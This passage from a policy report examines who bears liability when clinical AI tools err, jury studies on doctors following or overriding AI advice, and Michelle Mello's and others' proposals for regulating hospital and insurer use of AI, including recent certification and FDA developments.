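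Developers tend to use their contracts to argue against bearing the risk. HeartWise's licence, which helped it defeat the negligence claim in *Sampson*, left the final decision about patient care to the clinic. A developer never examines the patient, and even a tool that prevents many injuries will cause a few, so making the developer pay for every wrong output could drive a beneficial product off the market. This argument depends on the clinician being able to judge the output. Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that developers are using human review to shift responsibility for safety onto doctors, who cannot be a reliable failsafe. The argument also fails where no clinician makes the decision. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a possible sign that technology companies will accept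 some shared liability.

Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June, would give developers immunity from civil suits over errors that occur when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation and describe the product's known failures. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

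The RISE Act would give hospitals better information, but they and their doctors would still have to pay for the errors. Under the AI LEAD Act, Ms. Hale would not have to argue that software is a product, but she would still have to show what was wrong with the software. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Following the AI or overriding it

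In the meantime, doctors have to decide what to do with each recommendation. Toro-Tobon gives the example of an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it takes time and documentation, and the doctor may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

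Because malpractice law has tended to favour usual practice, Nicholson Price and colleagues predicted in 2019 that it could discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* lists their advice to physicians, including learning when to apply an algorithm and how much to trust it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the prediction on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany.

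Participants read about Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and she comes to harm in every version. Each participant read one version, imagined serving on the jury, and rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The averages for the 1,202 Americans in the 2026 analysis were:

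| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended that dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement added 0.42 points to the doctor's rating, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose added 0.29. Jurors seem to treat the software somewhat like a second opinion, and its support roughly makes up for a departure from custom. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the doctor's decision to accept or refuse made little difference to the rating. German courts rely on physicians as experts, and the 248 German physicians in the study also gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice.

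These results weaken Price's prediction, but they do not show that following AI is safe. Even the least popular decision had an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, on the reasonable side. The participants did not deliberate or hear opposing experts, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the 2,291 American participants under rules set in advance. The American answers also date from 2023, and opinions of AI may have changed considerably since.

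Jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly when an AI found what the radiologist missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 participants considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had caught it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient, according to Penn State, which is sensible because overruling a tool that raises many false alarms is easier to defend.

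The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. For a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI warning and missed a brain bleed. In one version, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist interpreted the scan first and looked again after seeing the AI's result. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) reports that the second look reduced the share who blamed the radiologist by about 22 percentage points. The patient's injury was equally severe in both versions, so the jurors were rewarding visible effort. But reading every scan twice uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

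Mello's advice fits these findings fairly well. She tells hospitals to record a tool's inputs, outputs and version, and the clinician's reasons for accepting or rejecting its recommendation. She also tells them to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. A log of ignored warnings could help a plaintiff, but keeping no log is also risky. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control.

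### Could it become negligent not to use AI?

In 2023 it would have seemed too early to ask who should bear the risk of using chatbots. That year, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello and Guha wrote in *ChatGPT and Physicians' Malpractice Risk* that chatbots' medical advice was not yet highly accurate, so physicians should use them only to supplement more traditional sources. That advice was reasonable at the time, but its factual basis is now out of date. By 2025 a Microsoft diagnostic system was solving up to 85% of a set of difficult written cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. Written cases are easier to score than real patients, and the physicians had to work without their usual reference materials, but a blanket warning about accuracy is no longer enough to decide who should bear the risk.

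Mello and Guha's warning that refusing a good tool may one day be malpractice has some precedent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for storm losses because the boats lacked working radios that would have received a weather warning. Few tugs carried such radios, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. This reasoning applies better to hospitals than to individual doctors. A doctor who ignores AI is fairly safe from liability under the custom test until most colleagues use it, but less safe in a state that has adopted the newer test of competent care.

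A plaintiff would still need to show more than a tool's average accuracy. If a patient like Mr. Park died in a hospital that never bought a sepsis alert, his family would have to show that the alert would have caught his case, and VitalSign would not have caught it. Berz similarly objects to basing responsibility solely on statistical performance, because an overall gain can hide systematic harm to a minority of patients. She would look instead at whether the institution had validated the tool and whether anyone could explain its outputs. Under that approach, the first hospitals to lose such a case would probably be those that owned a validated tool and left it switched off. The AMA already lists liability for the "use or non-use" of AI among its priorities for state legislation.

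### What would settle the allocation

Much of this disagreement is about who can prevent an injury at the lowest cost. Researchers could measure this by inserting known errors into a tool's output, under safe conditions, and counting how many of them clinicians catch at a normal working pace. If doctors catch nearly all of the wrong doses, it makes sense to hold them responsible for the rest, but if they miss half, the fact that a clinician made the final decision is a weak defence for the developer. The results will probably differ between a wrong dose shown on a screen and a sepsis alert that never appears, which is a good reason to judge tools one at a time, as Mello and Guha do.

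Malpractice insurers' files on closed claims include settlements missing from court opinions, and would show whether doctors, hospitals or developers actually pay. A confidential sample of licences would show how many hospitals obtain the indemnities that Mello and Guha recommend, and whether small hospitals ever do. If states adopt different rules, as Utah may by introducing shared liability, researchers could also compare injuries, prices and AI adoption before and after. Studies of mock juries cannot answer these questions, or show which rule would have prevented an injury, because they measure only whom people blame afterwards.

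## What Mello asks government to require, and who disagrees

Mello has asked Congress for rules that would apply before a patient is harmed and a lawsuit begins, when a hospital or insurer decides whether to use an AI tool and how to monitor it. Her argument for these rules changed considerably between the Senate hearing of February 2024 and the House hearing of September 2025.

### Rules for the hospital as well as the software

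Mello gave the senators three lessons from reviewing AI tools at Stanford. Most health care organisations have no robust process for vetting AI, and all of them need help. A review has to cover both the algorithm and how staff will use the tool. The federal government should set standards for organisations too, because a tool works well only if the organisation supports it.

Mello compared regulating only the algorithm to preventing car accidents with design standards alone, without driving licences or rules of the road. Her medical example was software that drafts replies to patients' emails. Developers trust doctors to edit the drafts carefully, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, makes this doubtful. Testing the model can't show whether the software is safe to use, because a faulty draft becomes dangerous when a doctor is too rushed to read it closely.

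Mello's model is the review process at Stanford, where data scientists check each proposed tool for bias and clinical usefulness and her team conducts interviews. She says a small effort turns up risks that neither the designers nor her team had thought of. She told the Senate that the team's recommendations sometimes stop a deployment, and told the House that they usually lead to better monitoring and training instead. She considers the process suitable for other hospitals. But she helps run it, and neither testimony includes figures on its cost or the errors it has prevented.

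To make other hospitals do something similar, Mello would use Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Few hospitals can do without Medicare's money, and to receive it they must meet its "conditions of participation". A new condition could require hospitals to have a process for vetting any AI tool that affects patient care and a plan for monitoring it afterwards. The Joint Commission, an independent non-profit body, already inspects hospitals for compliance with Medicare's conditions and could check this one too. Mello cites as a precedent the Common Rule, the federal regulations that made institutions invest in ethical review of research on people.

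Mello does not want Congress to write the detailed standards, because "we don't know what the best standards will be two years from now". A statute is slow to amend, so its standards could become irrelevant or discourage innovation without protecting anyone. She would have experts agree on standards and let agencies enforce them. Later developments support her argument, since her 2024 example was ChatGPT drafting emails and by 2026 hospitals were arguing with AI laboratories over agents. Her approach would give a lot of influence to whoever sits on the expert body. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which she recommends as a forum, has technology companies among its members, and she does not explain how it would stop them from settling on lenient standards.

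Her five requests were that Congress should:

1. require health care organisations to have robust processes for deciding whether planned uses of AI meet certain standards, including ethical review;
2. fund a network of assurance labs, shared bodies that would develop standards and help poorer organisations evaluate tools;
3. require developers to disclose whatever such a body considers essential for judging safety and ethics;
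4. work with the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, on clearer guidance about insurers' algorithms;
5. give federal agencies explicit authority to set standards for all types of health care AI.

The fifth request responds to courts' increasing insistence that Congress clearly authorize an agency to regulate something of great economic importance. It became more pressing less than five months after the hearing, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

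### Who would do the checking

Speakers at the Senate Finance Committee hearing printed as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026) disagreed about who is capable of checking these tools. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and gastroenterologist, leaned towards specialist societies such as the American College of Cardiology. Mello replied that physicians are good at spotting what will go wrong when physicians use a tool, but that their societies are not fully able to vet the rest. She preferred assurance labs. Mark Sendak, who builds AI tools at Duke University and co-leads the Health AI Partnership, thought outside testing was necessary but insufficient. He said each hospital must govern its own AI because hospitals differ. Cassidy answered that this "seems impossible" and that a small rural hospital "isn't going to do it".

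In written answers to other senators, Mello largely conceded the point. She thought it unrealistic to expect small rural facilities to develop much AI expertise soon, even with financial help. She thought they should handle staff training and fitting the tool into daily work, while larger organisations such as assurance labs should do the technical evaluation. If Congress wants rural hospitals to adopt tools that improve care without saving money, she wrote, it should subsidise adoption through grants, tax credits or higher payments. She did not want patients to pay surcharges for AI.

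This division of labour works better before a tool goes into use than afterwards. A lab could test VitalSign, the fictional sepsis alert, on records from many hospitals. But once a hospital is using the tool, someone there has to look for the cases it misses, and a rural hospital has few people to do that.

Sendak argued that rules serve only the few organisations already adopting AI, while most have thin margins and depend on their record-software vendor for expertise. Congress had once funded 62 regional centres to help poorer providers adopt electronic records, and he wanted similar practical help with AI, from specialist centres that would each assist a group of smaller hospitals. He also accepted that Medicare could require good practice, so his disagreement with Mello is mostly about what to fund first. He is probably right about that, because a hospital without the staff to follow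 a rule will just produce paperwork.

Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and researcher at Berkeley, proposed a test that would require less of hospitals. In 2019 he and his colleagues had found racial bias in a widely used algorithm for choosing patients who needed extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because the health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill, the algorithm ranked them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer would make developers state exactly what a tool predicts, then have an independent party measure its accuracy on data not used to develop it, both overall and for protected groups. The test would not require anyone to examine the model's inner workings or reveal trade secrets.

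Both steps are necessary. The biased algorithm predicted costs accurately, so it would have passed an accuracy test, and only an accurate label would have shown a hospital that it shouldn't be used to measure need. Even together, the steps don't test whether a tired nurse will notice a wrong output, which is Mello's main concern. Obermeyer disclosed that he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offers such testing for free with philanthropic support.

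Peter Shen of Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical imaging equipment, saw less need for new requirements. The FDA already makes developers declare what a regulated algorithm is for, and he thought this framework was sufficient for such tools. He mainly asked Medicare to pay for them separately and predictably for at least five years. His view is reasonable for software that measures brain volume on a scan, but he distinguished regulated tools from others such as generative AI, and most health care AI tools never go through FDA clearance.

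### Insurers and the 1.2-second review

Mello ended by telling the Senate that Congress should not forget health insurers, which use algorithms to help decide what care to pay for. Insurers are a good test of human review because a person officially makes the final decision, and the company may save money when that person refuses coverage.

Her example came from Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. Some plans used an algorithm from NaviHealth when deciding whether to approve care for older people leaving hospital. Reviewers were supposed only to take its output into account, but Mello said they had little discretion to overrule it. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that, according to an investigation, UnitedHealthcare, which bought NaviHealth in 2020, had pressed employees to follow the algorithm strictly. This is a different problem from automation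 bias, and better training would not solve it, because a reviewer may know that the output is wrong but fear the consequences of saying so.

A CMS rule already required Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a medical professional review the decision. Mello welcomed the rule but thought its key terms were too vague. She asked how much freedom a reviewer must have, and what separates using an algorithm from letting it drive the decision. She cited *Denial*, her paper with Sherri Rose on the same ambiguities, which *JAMA Health Forum* had scheduled for March 2024.

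In the Senate Finance Committee's record, Mello also cited a lawsuit alleging that physicians at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. She called this "human review in name only". Cigna's algorithm did not use AI, so a rule limited to AI would not cover the practice. She wanted CMS to define meaningful review, as the government had defined "meaningful use" of electronic records, and suggested that it consider when a reviewer must contact the patient's family or care team before denying a claim.

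Statistics on appeals can overstate how often people correct the algorithm's mistakes. In some Medicare Advantage plans, Mello said, reviewers reverse about 90% of the mistaken initial decisions that patients challenge. But patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, seldom appeal. If an insurer wrongly refuses care to 1,000 of them, 20 appeal and 18 win, the reversal rate is 90% but 982 people still go without care. Mello advised the committee's investigators to talk confidentially to front-line reviewers and ask what happens to them if they overrule the algorithm.

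Warren wanted to go further and have CMS ban algorithms from Medicare Advantage coverage decisions until it could verify that they follow Medicare's rules. This would put the burden of proof on the insurers, which hold the data. Mello asked instead for audits and precise guidance. Obermeyer's testimony is a reason to hesitate over a ban, because he thinks a well-designed algorithm could judge who needs a nursing home better than a doctor can. Still, Warren's proposal has an advantage over audits, which find a wrongful refusal only after the patient has gone without care.

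Medicare has since moved only a little, and partly in the other direction. In April 2025 CMS declined to finalise further guardrails it had proposed for AI in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 it began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services in traditional Medicare. Clinicians must make any decision to refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the savings, so the trial creates the kind of incentive Mello had told investigators to look for.

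### Oversight as a cure for distrust

By September 2025 Mello was presenting regulation as a way to get more AI into hospitals. She told the House that the main problem in the US market was low uptake rather than a shortage of inventions, and that a major cause was a "foundational trust deficit". She cited surveys in which 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI and only a third trusted health care organisations to use it responsibly. Some hospitals, she said, adopt a tool based on a sales pitch and "monitor" it by checking that the software is on.

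Mello asked government to require hospitals and insurers to have an AI governance process that meets certain standards, and to require developers to disclose how they designed their products and how well the products perform. She also asked it to fund independent research on tools in everyday use, and to have Medicare and Medicaid help pay for adopting and monitoring effective tools. Finally, she asked Congress to modernise the FDA's authority over software, which leaves out many tools and fits poorly with products that keep changing after clearance. Her requests do not include assurance labs, which were prominent in 2024.

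Mello's best case for disclosure concerns ambient scribes, programs that listen to a clinic visit and draft the doctor's note. Hospitals usually tell clinicians to check the drafts but not what to look for, and they buy scribes because clinicians are short of time. A developer might disclose that its scribe does worse when the patient raises more than two health problems, brings another person along or speaks with an Indian accent. The hospital could then tell doctors to read those notes with special care, and could study whether they catch the errors. Developers could give this information to every customer, including those that wouldn't know to ask, in a short standard document known as a model card.

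The claim about low uptake now needs some qualification. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, reports an AMA survey that put AI use among physicians at 81%. That figure may include doctors who use only an AI scribe, so it does not show that hospitals have adopted the diagnostic tools Mello has in mind. But distrust has clearly not kept AI out of medicine. Mello also testified that many of the other tools save no money and cost a good deal to monitor, which is a simpler explanation for their slow adoption. Wide use strengthens her original safety argument, since more patients now encounter tools that perhaps nobody has vetted.

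### What has become of the proposals

Private bodies have taken up the governance proposal. The Joint Commission (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would partner with CHAI and planned to produce playbooks and a certification programme. Their first guidance came out on 17 September, two weeks after Mello's House testimony, and recommended local validation and monitoring, according to the AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). It was non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The certification followed in 2026, and Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes it as recognition for hospitals that can demonstrate governance, safeguards and monitoring.

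The Joint Commission's AI certification is close to what Mello suggested in 2024, except that it is voluntary, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*, which also says that hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation may apply. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains that the programme assesses an organisation's practices and does not certify individual AI products, so a certified rural hospital would still need somebody to test the tool.

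Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, writes that the system had been refining its AI governance for years and that private groups are trying to set guardrails while federal regulation lags. Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026), for *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, that they had designed the scheme for small rural clinics too. Cassidy's doubt will stand until many such clinics have earned the certificate. A voluntary certificate appeals most to organisations that already do the governance work, which is the reason for making that work a condition of Medicare payment.

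The American College of Radiology, a specialist society, is now attempting something like what Cassidy had in mind. It will accredit radiology facilities for how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. Jeffries (2026) reported the plan on 2 December in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. Mello had doubted that societies could vet the tools, but the college will judge facilities, which is closer to the task she thought physicians could do well.

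Mello told the House that developers do not have to disclose any particular information when they pitch a tool, which was slightly too broad. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required makers of certified electronic health record software to give users details of how the predictive tools they supply with it were designed and tested. The rule does not cover developers that sell a separate product directly to a hospital. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping the requirement.

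On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after they reach the market. The agency is acting unusually early, since MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper would rank risk on two scales, how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow from relying on a wrong output. A program that gives a risk score for future heart disease ranks lower on independence than one that tells a patient to go to an emergency department. The independence scale includes some of what Mello asked for, because it takes account of how much room the software leaves for human judgement.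 But it still describes the product, and one hospital may use the same product much more carefully than another.

Generative AI also complicates Obermeyer's proposal. The FDA warns, in its paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. An independent lab can score a program that predicts one number much more easily than one that can answer any question in any wording. Monitoring in real use therefore becomes more important, and that work again falls partly on hospitals.

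The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA not to regulate software outside the legal definition of a device.

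AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, had earlier argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). AdvaMed may be right about software that already counts as a device, but only Congress can give the FDA authority over tools that aren't devices.
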